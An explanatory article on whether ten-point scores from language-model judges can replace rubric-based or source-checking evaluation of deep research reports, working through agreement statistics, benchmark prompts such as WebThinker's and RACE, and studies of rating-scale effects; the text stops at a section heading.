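# Can ten-point scores from a language-model judge replace rubric or evidence-based evaluation of generated reports?

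## How a language model grades a report, and what would make the grade reliable

A deep research system is an AI system that takes a question, searches for sources over many steps and writes a long report with citations. Google launched one in late 2024, and OpenAI followed in February 2025. By November 2026 there were enough of them for *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) to compare nine side by side. People use the reports as market analyses, policy briefs and literature surveys, so their quality matters. A quick way to assess it is to ask a large language model, known in this role as an LLM judge, for a mark out of ten on qualities such as comprehensiveness or coherence. The question is whether these marks can replace slower methods, which test a report against a list of requirements or against its sources.

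### Why the reports are hard to grade

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in the survey *Deep Research*, describe four parts of a deep research system. A planner splits the question into smaller ones, a search component finds and filters documents, a memory stores intermediate findings and drops stale ones, and a writer turns the remaining findings into a text with citations. The parts run in a loop, so a surprising document can lead to a new plan. Java, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Deep Research*, argue that a task counts as deep research if it requires many pieces of information and some real reasoning to find, process or combine them, whether or not it produces a long report. They separate the list of claims that the search produces from the prose written from it. This is useful for grading because a well-written report can have thin findings.

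There is rarely one right answer to compare a report with. Wu and colleagues give the example of two reports on Japan's elderly consumer market. One contains long-range estimates and tests how far they depend on the assumptions, while the other divides older consumers into groups and looks for business opportunities. Both complete the task, and a reader could reasonably prefer either.

Length is another obstacle because it makes expert reading slow and expensive. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the typical output as 5,000 to more than 50,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), experts paid about $31 an hour needed 45 to 50 minutes to read three reports and rank them by preference. Detailed grading takes far longer. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) puts it at roughly tens of hours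 per investment report for each annotator.

### Three ways of grading

For a holistic score, the judge receives the question, the report and a prompt that names a broad quality, and it returns one number for the whole text, often with a sentence or two of justification. The judge also decides which parts of the report to weigh and how many points to deduct for a gap, without reporting these choices. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes this discretion as a source of disagreement between judges, since one may consider an aspect of "comprehensiveness" that another overlooks.

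A rubric breaks the task into specific requirements. An LLM judge usually still does the marking, but it assesses one requirement at a time. In Sharma and colleagues' scheme, each rubric item has a weight between −5 and 5, with negative weights for faults. The judge marks each item as satisfied (1), partly satisfied (0.5) or not satisfied (0). The score is the sum of each item's weight times its mark, divided by the sum of the positive weights.

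An evidence check splits the report into claims. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical procedure, called FACT. A model extracts each statement with the web address cited for it and removes duplicates. A program then fetches the page, and the model decides whether its text supports the statement. FACT calculates the share of statements that their cited pages support and the average number of supported statements per task.

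An invented report shows how different the outputs look. It addresses what it would cost a city of 300,000 people to replace its diesel buses with battery-electric ones, and what could go wrong. The report is well organised, runs to 6,000 words and contains 40 distinct statements with a cited page, but it never mentions that batteries lose range in cold weather.

A judge asked for comprehensiveness might return 8 out of 10, with the remark that the report covers costs, infrastructure and risks in depth. A short rubric for the same report might come out like this (an illustration, like all the numbers in this example):

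| Rubric item | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the purchase price of both kinds of bus | 5 | satisfied | 5 |
| Covers chargers and the grid connection | 5 | partly satisfied | 2.5 |
| Discusses loss of range in cold weather | 4 | not satisfied | 0 |
| States a total cost and its assumptions | 4 | satisfied | 4 |
| Compares a city that has already converted | 2 | satisfied | 2 |
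| Presents a manufacturer's range figure as the range in service | −3 | satisfied (the fault is there) | −3 |

The points add up to 10.5 and the positive weights to 20, so the score is 0.53. If the evaluator allows no half marks, the score drops to 0.40 for the same report.

The evidence check might find that the cited pages support 34 of the 40 statements, or 85%, and list the six failures. In one of them, the report says a battery bus costs 40% more than a diesel bus, while the cited page says it costs twice as much. If the report also contains twelve claims with no citation, FACT skips them. Han and colleagues' method checks some of them by tracing an uncited sentence back to an earlier sentence it depends on, then testing it against the source cited there.

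Even the 34 supported statements may not all be true. The manufacturer's brochure gives a range of 400 kilometres on one charge, so the citation holds, but buses on a winter timetable may manage much less. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) likewise warns that when FACT finds that a page supports a claim, this does not establish that the page is authoritative or the claim correct. Checking citation support is therefore only a partial check of factual correctness.

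### Reliability and validity

If the judge grades the bus report ten times and returns an 8 each time, its grading is reliable in the sense of being repeatable. Validity concerns whether the 8 measures comprehensiveness. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from measurement theory in the social sciences. Random error, which scatters repeated measurements, reduces reliability, while systematic error, which shifts them all in the same direction, reduces validity.

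A judge can easily give consistent scores while measuring the wrong quality. Suppose an editor adds a good but clumsily written section on cold weather to the bus report, improving its coverage but making it less fluent. If a judge asked to score coverage in practice responds to fluency, it will give the old version an 8 and the new one a 7 on every run. Repeated grading would not reveal the error, because the scores are stable. This failure is called poor discriminant validity, which means that a score for one quality picks up another.

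Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) turn the idea into two measurements in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. The first is the probability that the verdict stays the same when an edit doesn't affect the quality being judged, such as one that only tidies the sentences. The second is the probability that the verdict changes when an edit does affect that quality. They show that neither probability limits the other. Their comparison is a thermometer stuck at one reading, which is perfectly stable but doesn't respond to temperature at all.

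Averaging repeated grades is the usual remedy for an unreliable judge, and it reduces random error. But if the judge is grading fluency instead of what it was asked to grade, the average will just be a more precise measure of fluency. To catch that error, evaluators need something outside the judge: a deliberate change to a report, a human reader, or the sources. Human readers are the most common choice, but Chehbouni and colleagues caution that human scores may not be valid either, since studies often define the qualities vaguely and annotators interpret the definitions differently.

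### Measuring agreement with a human grader

Most evidence about judges consists of agreement statistics, and whether a judge looks good can depend on which statistic is used. The table below gives made-up marks for five reports from a human and two judges. The lenient judge always gives two points more than the human. The uneven judge gives the same average as the human but swaps the order of A and B, and of D and E.

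| Illustrative scores | Human | Lenient judge | Uneven judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Report B | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Report C | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Report D | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Report E | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| Pairwise agreement with the human | | 100% | 80% |
| Spearman's rho | | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Kendall's tau | | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| ICC (absolute agreement) | | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Macro-F1, with a pass mark of 6 | | 0.58 | 1.00 |

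Pairwise agreement is the share of report pairs that two graders put in the same order. Five reports make ten pairs, and the uneven judge gets eight of them right. Random guessing would get about five right, so 80% agreement is only about 30 percentage points better than chance. Whole-number scores out of ten easily produce ties, which complicate the count. Wu and colleagues let their human readers choose either report or call a tie, and this third option lowers the agreement expected by chance.

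Rank correlation compares whole orderings on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). Kendall's tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by all pairs. For the uneven judge, this is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. Spearman's rho uses the difference d between each report's two ranks and, with n reports and no ties, equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)). The uneven judge misplaces four reports by one rank each, so rho is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The same two swaps give 80% pairwise agreement, a rho of 0.8 and a tau of 0.6, so figures from different studies are comparable only if they use the same statistic.

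None of these measures detects leniency. The lenient judge has a perfect rank correlation even though it never gives the same score as the human. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) shows that ordinary correlation has the same problem, because a judge can reach 1.0 while being consistently harsh or generous.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, does register it. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. Here the variance of interest is the real spread between reports, and everything else (noise, a generous grader) only swells the denominator. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, use the version for absolute agreement between single graders:

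ICC = (MS_I − MS_E) / (MS_I + (k − 1)·MS_E + (k/n)·(MS_R − MS_E))

For n reports and k graders, MS_I is the mean square (a standard measure of variation) between reports, MS_R is the mean square between graders, and MS_E is the mean square for the remaining variation. For the human and the lenient judge, these are 5, 10 and 0, and k/n is 0.4, so the ICC is 5 / (5 + 0.4 × 10) = 0.56. A second version of the ICC measures only consistency. It leaves the difference between graders out of the denominator and equals 1 here. Liljequist and colleagues recommend looking at both versions, since a gap between them is a sign of systematic error.

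The ICC also depends on how much the reports differ from one another. If the human marks had been more spread out, at 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, the same two-point leniency would have given an ICC of 0.83. A low ICC can therefore mean that the judge is poor or that the reports are very similar.

Macro-F1 measures how well the judge's verdicts match the human's when the verdicts are categories, such as the marks on rubric items. For each category, precision is the share of the judge's verdicts in it that match the human's, and recall is the share of the human's verdicts in it that the judge also gives. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the categories. With a pass mark of 6, the human passes two reports and the lenient judge passes four, so the lenient judge's macro-F1 is 0.58. The uneven judge's is 1, because neither of its swaps moves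 a report across the pass mark.

The averaging matters most when one verdict is rare. If a human marks 90 of 100 rubric items as met, a judge that marks every item as met agrees with the human 90% of the time, but it misses all ten omissions and its macro-F1 is 0.47.

How closely a language-model judge should be expected to agree with humans depends on how well humans agree with each other. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning in German law, treats the reliability of a single human reviewer as the ceiling for a judge's agreement. If two experts order only two-thirds of report pairs the same way, it makes little sense to fault a judge for agreeing with them on less than 90%.

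### What "substitute" could mean

Evaluators want scores for at least four purposes, and a judge might serve one and fail another.

Ranking systems is the task that tolerates the most error in a judge's scores. Hwang and colleagues separate agreement on individual reports from agreement on systems, where evaluators first average over many reports. Suppose one system's reports always deserve half a point more than another's, and the judge's mark for any report is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. On one question, the judge orders the two reports correctly about 59% of the time. Averaged over a hundred questions, the better system scores higher about 99% of the time, if the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. Averaging does not remove systematic errors. If the judge rewards length and one system writes longer reports, that system gains on all hundred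 questions.

Ranking individual reports means choosing the better of two answers to the same question, so the judge's errors don't average out across questions. The relevant evidence is pairwise agreement or rank correlation within each question, not a near-perfect correlation between system averages. Leniency doesn't harm the ranking, so the lenient judge in the table would rank the reports perfectly.

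Certifying one report as accurate takes more than ranking reports in the right order. The report has to pass a threshold, so its score must also be at the right level. The score must also reflect whether the claims are true, and agreement with human readers is evidence of that only if those readers opened the sources. A single wrong price can make the bus report unusable for a city treasurer, even if the other claims are sound.

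Diagnosing faults requires knowing what went wrong and where. A reader can't tell from the 8 for comprehensiveness that the cold-weather section is missing, whereas the rubric has a line for it and the evidence check lists six statements to correct. A judge can also write comments that identify faults, and these may well be useful to a developer. But evidence that its scores agree with a human's does not show that its comments are right.

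## What ten-point prompts ask the judge to do, and what they leave out

An LLM judge scores a report using only its prompt and what it learned in training. If the prompt contains no sources, the score can't reflect what the sources say, even if it agrees closely with other graders' scores. Research teams usually print their prompts in an appendix, so readers can check what a score could reflect before looking at any agreement statistics.

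### WebThinker's prompt, step by step

*WebThinker* (2025) introduced an open-source deep research system that drafts and edits its report while still searching. Li, Jin and colleagues evaluated the system's reports on 30 questions from Glaive, a synthetic collection of more than 22 million questions on subjects such as the sciences, education and creative writing.

The judge reads the question, then the full reports from five systems, in random order and labeled A to E, and then the question again. It scores each report out of ten on four criteria, which the prompt describes in one sentence each. A comprehensive report should cover as much as possible, and a thorough one should go beyond the surface in each section. A factual report should contain few factual errors, and a coherent one should stay on topic.

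According to the prompt's notes, a satisfactory performance deserves around 5, and the judge should not go above 8 or below 3 without substantial reasoning. The judge also does not need to consider citations. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o grade separately with the same prompt, and the published score is the average of the two. Grading five systems on 30 questions takes 60 model calls and produces 1,200 scores.

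| Average score out of 10 | Compr. | Thor. | Fact. | Coh. | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG with Qwen2.5-72B | 5.7 | 5.3 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| Grok 3 DeeperSearch | 6.4 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| RAG with DeepSeek-R1 | 6.6 | 6.4 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Deep Research | 8.1 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| WebThinker, base version | 8.4 | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| WebThinker, RL version | 8.3 | 8.4 | 7.7 | 7.9 | 8.1 |

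Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a simpler method in which a program fetches documents and a model writes from them. The RL version of WebThinker was further trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from comparisons between its better and worse attempts.

The prompt doesn't list what a comprehensive answer would cover, so the judge has to come up with a list itself or infer one from the five reports. Showing the reports together makes a gap easy to notice if, for example, four reports on electric buses discuss cold weather and the fifth doesn't. But if all five leave it out, probably none of them loses a point.

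The drawback is that a report's score may depend on which other reports are in the prompt, so an 8 among weak reports may not mean the same as an 8 among strong ones. The table has six systems and the prompt has room for only five, so the scores can't all come from the same set of reports.

The note about citations makes practical sense because WebThinker's own instructions for writing a section tell the model that it need not mention citations or references. A judge that rewarded citations would have put WebThinker's reports at a disadvantage against systems that supply them. But the note also excludes a quality that matters to anyone who wants to check a report, since a system need not lose points for made-up references or gain any for careful ones.

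The advice about the scale seems to have had limited effect. A 5 is meant to mark satisfactory work, but even the weakest system averages 5.9, and the best three are around 8, where the judge is supposed to need substantial reasons to go higher. The reports may have been that good, but we can't tell from the scores alone because the prompt gives no example of a report that deserves a 5.

There is some evidence that the four scores capture different qualities of a report rather than a single general impression. Li, Jin and colleagues also tested WebThinker without its tools for checking and editing the draft. Coherence fell from 7.9 to 6.9, while the other scores fell by 0.1 to 0.4. This is roughly what one would expect if the judges could distinguish a poorly organized report from one with too little content.

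Li, Jin and colleagues report no human validation of the scores. They explain that each system's reports have distinctive features, so human graders could easily recognise which system wrote which report and would be biased, and they regard grading by models as more impartial. Recognition is a real problem, but a language model processes the same features and may have biases of its own.

Other developers have used human graders anyway. For *QUEST* (2026), four annotators ranked the reports of four systems on 100 tasks, with the names hidden and the order shuffled. OpenAI's system had the best average rank (1.83), followed by Gemini's (2.09), QUEST (2.29) and Tongyi DeepResearch (3.79). The annotators could still have recognized a system by its writing style, but they did not rank the developers' own system first.

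### Thirty questions and a gap of 0.1

Li, Jin and colleagues write that WebThinker outperforms Gemini, 8.0 to 7.9. They publish no error margins, so readers have to estimate whether the 0.1 gap is meaningful.

The paper gives only averages, so I assume that the per-question differences between WebThinker's and Gemini's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point. With 30 questions, the standard error of the average difference is then 1/√30, or about 0.18, which is larger than the gap between the two systems. A 95% confidence interval for WebThinker's lead would run from about −0.26 to 0.46, so a different set of 30 questions could easily have put Gemini ahead.

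Even if the standard deviation were 0.5, the standard error would be 0.09 and the gap would still be only about one standard error. Rounding adds uncertainty, because scores reported as 8.0 and 7.9 could be almost equal or almost 0.2 apart. With a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 0.1 would reach two standard errors only with about 400 questions.

Li, Jin and colleagues treat the same difference in two ways. The RL version scores 0.1 points higher than the base version, and they call the effect of that training on reports minimal. By that standard, the lead over Gemini is also minimal. But the 1.2-point lead over RAG with DeepSeek-R1 is more than six standard errors under the same assumption, and no plausible choice of questions would reverse it.

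*RubricAtlas* (2026), a larger benchmark, gives an idea of how much noise to expect. It scores the completeness of ten systems' reports from 0 to 100 on 98 tasks, with 95% margins of about 4 points either way. One system with 56.5 points could rank anywhere from second to seventh when the tasks are resampled. If the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, it would be about 7 points either way with 30 tasks, or 0.7 on a ten-point scale.

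That margin applies to one system's average. The difference between two systems on the same questions usually varies less, because a hard question tends to lower both scores. Still, its margin would have to be several times smaller for a gap of 0.1 on 30 questions to be informative. More questions would not remove a systematic error, such as a bias toward one system's style that both judges share.

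### A factuality score without sources

WebThinker's judges score factuality without seeing any sources, but they can still detect some signs of error. Language models retain a great deal from training, so they can recognise a wrong date for a famous event. They can also detect when a report contradicts itself or a total doesn't match its parts. Because the judges see five reports side by side, they can detect when one gives a different figure from the rest.

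The bus report from the previous section understates the price of a battery bus, and a judge would catch this only if it had learned the prices in training. If another report in the batch gave the correct figure, the judge could detect the disagreement but not tell which figure was right. If all the systems had copied the same wrong figure from the same website, their agreement would look like confirmation. Recent facts are the hardest to check because they may be newer than the judge's training data, and they are often the reason people use a system that can search.

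The wording of the criterion makes this worse. A report meets it by having few factual errors, so an error that the judge doesn't recognise doesn't lower the score. A 7.7 for factuality therefore means something like "the judge noticed few errors". It may help screen for gross mistakes, but it doesn't estimate how many claims are true.

Across the six systems in WebThinker's table, the correlation between factuality and comprehensiveness is 0.98, and the three systems with the highest comprehensiveness all score exactly 7.7 for factuality. This pattern would appear if the judges, unable to check the claims, gave higher factuality scores to reports that looked thorough. But better systems may also be better at both, and six averages are a small sample.

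In another of the paper's tests, WebThinker's factuality score dropped from 7.7 to 7.5 without the Deep Web Explorer, the module that searches, follows links and extracts information from pages. The scores don't show whether the module contributes little to accuracy or the judges miss what it contributes.

*DynamicBench* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measures the accuracy of reports separately from their other qualities. The reports cover recent developments, such as the semiconductor industry from 2024 to 2025. A model turns each report's key details into question-and-answer pairs, searches for evidence on the web and in 148,589 annual reports from 10,338 companies, and labels each pair correct, incorrect or impossible to determine. Accuracy is the share of pairs labelled correct. Completeness, readability, applicability and length each get a score from 1 to 10, which the paper reports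 out of 100.

Seven language models wrote reports without any documents to draw on. LongWriter, a model built to produce very long texts, had the highest accuracy (68.0) but the lowest scores on the other four scales, including 45.4 for completeness and 62.4 for readability. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest accuracy (40.8) and the second-highest readability (77.6). Only 10 of the 21 possible pairs of models were in the same order on completeness as on accuracy, about as many as expected by chance.

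When the models received documents, the two measures agreed on 15 of the 21 pairs, so fluency and completeness can sometimes be a guide to accuracy. The accuracy figures need caution, though, because a pair can count as correct when the search merely finds no discrepancy, which favours reports whose claims are vague or hard to check. Li, Sun and colleagues report no comparison with human graders for either kind of score. Their overall average gives accuracy one fifth of the weight, the same as length.

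Several other teams keep factual checking separate from the quality judge. The scoring prompt in *DeepResearchEval* (2026) forbids the judge to evaluate factual accuracy because a separate system handles it. This design seems more honest because a reader won't mistake a high quality score for evidence that the facts were checked. But the score doesn't measure factual accuracy, so it can't be used without the separate check.

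### What the numbers stand for

WebThinker's prompt defines only one score on its scale, a 5 for satisfactory work. A prompt can improve on this by describing more of the levels, as Li, Sun and colleagues do for DynamicBench in bands of two points. When the judge scores completeness, a 5 or 6 means that the report covers most of the necessary parts but needs considerable improvement, and a 7 or 8 means that it needs only small changes.

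Such descriptions probably stop a judge from treating 5 as a failing mark for one report and a decent mark for the next. But the ten scores share only five descriptions, so nothing distinguishes a 7 from an 8. The prompt also doesn't list the "necessary parts", which leaves that phrase as open to interpretation as "comprehensive".

*DeepResearchEval* uses an even finer scale. Its judge scores each criterion from 0 to 10 with two decimal places, and should rarely score above 9. The prompt describes only a handful of levels for these 1,001 possible scores, and gives the judge no way to distinguish a 7.35 from a 7.45.

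A baseline prompt in *Super Research* (2026) is at the other extreme. The judge receives the question and the report and scores two qualities from 0 to 10, with no description of the levels. The first quality, breadth, is how comprehensively the report covers "the necessary key facts". The prompt also calls this recall, which usually means the share of relevant items found, so calculating it requires a list of those items. The judge has no such list, so it must decide for itself what the key facts are and estimate the share from memory, in one step and without writing anything down.

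Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, used a scale from 0 to 4 and described every score. Their notes to the judge match WebThinker's almost word for word, with the numbers rescaled. Under these notes, a satisfactory performance deserves around 2, and scores above 3 or below 1 need substantial reasoning. Their reference list does not include WebThinker, so the two prompts may share an earlier source.

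Much of Fan and colleagues' evaluation differs from WebThinker's. The judge, GPT-4o, scores one report at a time on content, structure, language and originality, then answers a fifth question about whether it likes the report overall. Separate checks cover repetition and whether the cited pages support the text. Fan and colleagues also adjusted their prompts until the scores came close to those of three human experts, a step that WebThinker's evaluation lacks.

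Asking the judge to be sparing with high marks worked no better here. It scored four commercial systems on five qualities, and 18 of the 20 averages are above 3. The overall score also doesn't summarise the other four. Gemini's specific scores range from 3.15 to 3.65, but its overall score is 2.93, the lowest of the four systems. Fan and colleagues suspect that the judge may penalise very long reports, and Gemini's were the longest, averaging over 9,000 tokens.

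The originality criterion depends on how a report uses its source materials, which the judge never sees. A report gets 0 if it is a patchwork or direct copy of those materials and 4 if it thoroughly reworks them. The judge can notice abrupt changes of style that suggest pasting, but it can't tell a smoothly copied passage from original analysis. In the results, this score is labelled "insightfulness", which is a different quality from originality.

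The order of the output is less important but may still affect the scores. Fan and colleagues' format puts the reasons first, so the model can use them to choose the scores. *Super Research* puts the scores first, so unless the model has worked through the report before it starts its answer, it can only use the reason to justify scores it has already written.

A ten-point scale can be used to score a specific criterion instead of a broad quality. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) has the judge score how well a report matches one rubric item, using an integer from 1 to 10. The judge still has to decide what a 6 means, but the rubric item settles what to look for, which is the larger decision in a holistic score.

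### RACE: scoring against a reference report

Du and colleagues built a more elaborate method, called RACE, for DeepResearch Bench. In preliminary experiments, a judge scoring reports in isolation tended to give uniformly high marks, which hid real differences. So they showed the judge a second report on the same task and had it score both.

RACE starts from four qualities: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. The judge model assigns each quality a weight based on the task, and RACE averages the weights over several attempts. For example, the weights for a study of whether to invest in electric-car charging stations are 0.30 for comprehensiveness, 0.35 for insight, 0.20 for instruction following and 0.15 for readability.

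The model then writes specific criteria for each quality, again with weights that add up to 1. For a task on remote work and commercial property, one criterion is whether the report examines how the effects differ between cities. RACE is therefore close to a rubric, except that a model writes the criteria and each one gets a score from 0 to 10 instead of a verdict.

DeepResearch Bench uses a language model to remove all citations and reference lists from a report before scoring it, because long or complex citation formats can interfere with the judging. As in WebThinker, the quality score therefore doesn't cover sourcing, but DeepResearch Bench checks that separately with FACT.

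The judge next scores the report and the reference on every criterion. If s is a report's mark on criterion k of quality d, w the weight of that criterion and W the weight of the quality, the calculation is:

S_d = Σ_k w_{d,k} · s_{d,k}

S_int = Σ_d W_d · S_d

S_final = S_int(report) / (S_int(report) + S_int(reference))

Suppose the bus report gets 6 for comprehensiveness, 5 for insight and 8 for each of the other two, and the reference gets 8 for everything. With the weights from the charging-station example, the bus report's intermediate score is 1.8 + 1.75 + 1.6 + 1.2 = 6.35. Its final score is 6.35 / (6.35 + 8) = 0.443, or 44.3 on the published scale of 0 to 100.

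A score of 50 therefore means "as good as the reference". The formula also makes differences between reports look smaller. Against a reference with 8 points, a perfect report gets 55.6 and a mediocre one with 5 points gets 38.5. The four commercial systems in the original test scored between 40.24 (Grok) and 48.88 (Gemini). Grok's score corresponds to only about two-thirds of the reference's marks, even though it looks close to Gemini's. Du and colleagues advise readers to look at the ranking and proportions rather than the absolute values.

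Dividing by the sum removes only one kind of leniency. If the judge inflates both reports' marks by 10%, the final score stays the same, but if it adds a whole point to both, the bus report's score rises slightly, to 45.0.

The drawback is that every score now depends on the reference. Du and colleagues took theirs from the April 2025 version of Gemini's deep research system, and they also tested a Gemini system. A judge biased towards Gemini's way of organising a report could favour both. The reference is itself a generated report, so it does not supply the missing evidence about facts. If it contains the same wrong bus price as the report being judged, the comparison will not expose the mistake. The reference also goes out of date, which matters for how RACE treats outdated reports, discussed with the experiments in a later section.

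Some evaluations are now designed around showing the judge a reference. *CogGen* (2026) has the judge score a report and a reference side by side on a scale from 1 to 5. The judge must also write at least 150 words of comparison and list specific evidence from both texts. A developer can at least check whether that evidence is in the reports, which isn't possible with a score alone.

### The case for a simple score

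One good reason to use these prompts is that they cost little and save experts' time. RACE costs about 13 cents per query with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and about 4 cents with the smaller o4-mini. In the human comparison for the same benchmark, each expert spent about an hour and a half per query assessing four reports. With three experts on each of 50 queries, this came to 225 hours.

Checking evidence is cheaper than hiring experts but still laborious. In Fan and colleagues' test, OpenAI reports averaged 109 pairs of a claim and its source, and the judge assessed each pair separately. Checking 100 such reports would take nearly 11,000 judgments, plus the work of fetching the pages, whereas the team's quality prompt would need 100 calls.

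Because grading costs little, an evaluation could also cover a few hundred questions, which would make its results more certain than WebThinker's. Producing the reports is probably harder than grading them, since commercial systems don't always allow automation. Fan and colleagues generated and downloaded the reports of three systems by hand.

A simple prompt also works on any question, because no expert has to write a rubric first and no one has to find a reference report good enough to compare against. Fan and colleagues cite this as an advantage over DeepResearch Bench, since their method can assess a single report directly. This is very useful for a developer who changes a system every week and wants to know whether its reports have become more orderly.

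A holistic judge can grade reports that an evidence check can't handle. WebThinker's writing instructions, for example, do not call for citations, and FACT gives a task an accuracy of zero if the report has no cited statements to test, whether or not its claims are true. A judge using a ten-point prompt still scores such a report. Its coherence score may be sensible, but it also scores factuality, and the prompt gives it nothing to check the report's claims against.

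## Tests of the rating scale itself

The evaluations described so far use scales that end at 4, 5, 10 or 100. If a judge simply converted its assessment of a report into a number, the choice of scale would hardly matter, because 4 out of 5 and 8 out of 10 would mean the same thing. Some researchers have tested this by changing only the range of numbers and keeping the texts and criteria fixed. Others have asked the same judge to grade the same text again with the same scale and criteria.

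### Three scales, six judges and twelve people

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li et al., January 2026) compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 on 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. Some items were pairs of sentences to score for similarity, and others were news summaries or chatbot answers to open-ended questions. Twelve graduate students scored every item on every scale, with about a week between sessions to make their earlier scores harder to remember. Six LLM judges also scored every item on every scale: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B and the much smaller Mistral 7B.

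The table shows the ICC for absolute agreement between the average human score and the average judge score.

| Human–LLM agreement (ICC) | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxic language (ToxiGen) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral dilemmas (MoralChoice) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
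| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| All 150 items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |

The 0–10 scale came last on five of the six benchmarks and first on MT-Bench. Of the items tested, summaries and chatbot answers are the most like research reports, and the scale came last on summaries but first on chatbot answers.

The differences between scales are also modest. On the 0–10 scale, the human and judge averages differed by 12.2% of the range, or about 1.2 points. On the 0–5 scale, they differed by 11.1%, equivalent to 1.1 points out of ten. The choice of judge mattered more. On the 0–5 scale, GPT-4o's ICC with the human average was 0.816 and Mistral's was 0.596.

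The weak result for 0–10 may come more from the human raters than from the judges. The judges agreed with one another slightly better on 0–10 (0.950) than on 0–5 (0.944). Among the six male raters, however, agreement fell from 0.904 on 0–5 to 0.836 on 0–10, while among the six women it barely changed (0.933 and 0.932). The judges' agreement with the men fell by 0.088, and with the women by 0.026. In groups this small, one or two people who used the ten-point scale differently could account for much of the gap.

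Li and colleagues also repeated the comparison for Llama and Gemini at four temperatures (settings that control how randomly a model chooses words). The 0–5 scale beat the 0–10 scale all eight times, by 0.007 to 0.071, so random sampling by the judges is unlikely to explain the difference. But every run used the same items and human scores, so the difference could still come from something unusual about them.

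The study is only indirect evidence about grading long reports, since none of its items is a long report with dozens of claims. With 25 items, an ICC near 0.57 has a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.27 either way. Comparing scales on the same items narrows the uncertainty, but a difference of 0.1 on one benchmark could still be due to chance. Raters could use fractions on all three scales, such as 3.7 out of 5, so the study tests the range of the scale and not the effect of restricting scores to whole numbers. The study's judges also ran without their reasoning modes, whereas DeepSeek-R1, one of WebThinker's two judges, reasons at length before it answers. The study makes 0–5 a reasonable default for a new evaluation, but it is not enough to discount existing scores because they are out of ten.

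### The reliability illusion

The judges' intraclass correlation (ICC) with one another on the 0–5 scale was 0.944 over all 150 items. Within individual benchmarks, it was 0.969 for sentence similarity but only 0.632 for chatbot answers and 0.573 for summaries. Human raters reached 0.930 on the same summaries. Li and colleagues call the judges' high overall agreement a "reliability illusion".

Pooling very different tasks widens the spread between items, which raises the intraclass correlation (ICC), and the tasks with clear answers then dominate the result. An evaluator could produce the same effect by mixing twenty decent research reports with twenty blank pages. The ICC would rise because the judges would agree almost perfectly on which pages were blank, but they would be no better at telling the decent reports apart.

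The benchmark figures may themselves be flattering, because they appear to describe the average of a whole panel, which is steadier than any one member. If R₁ is the ICC for one rater and R_k the ICC for the average of k raters, then:

R_k = k·R₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·R₁)

By this formula, 0.573 for six judges corresponds to 0.18 for a single judge, which is the figure that applies to a developer who uses one judge. The 0.930 for twelve people corresponds to 0.53 for one person.

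### One judge on several scales

Li and colleagues also had each judge score all 5,497 items in the benchmarks on each of the three scales. They converted the scores to a common range and measured how consistent each judge's scores were across the scales. The average ICC was about 0.95 on toxic language and moral dilemmas, but 0.74 on MT-Bench, where it ranged from 0.48 for Mistral to 0.87 for Llama.

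*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test with newer judges and 13 scoring ranges, some deliberately odd. When GPT-5-mini scored answers to Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, its average was 97.4% of the maximum on 0–5 and 93.3% on 0–10. On IFEval, which tests whether answers follow explicit instructions, 20% of individual scores differed by more than a tenth of the scale between 0–5 and 0–10. Some of that difference is run-to-run noise, which the comparison doesn't subtract.

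Averaged over all the ranges, such jumps affected 19.9% of scores on tasks that call for judgment and 11.8% on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Grading a report calls for judgment, so the higher figure is probably more relevant.

Stronger models' scores also shift when the rating scale changes, but less than weaker models' scores do. Kim and colleagues switched 17 judge models from a 0–5 scale to an unusual 0.74–1.48 scale on science and mathematics questions. The switch changed 12.7% of GPT-5.4's scores by more than a tenth of the scale, 13.7% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, and 99.1% of the small Llama 3.1 8B's.

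### Grading the same text again

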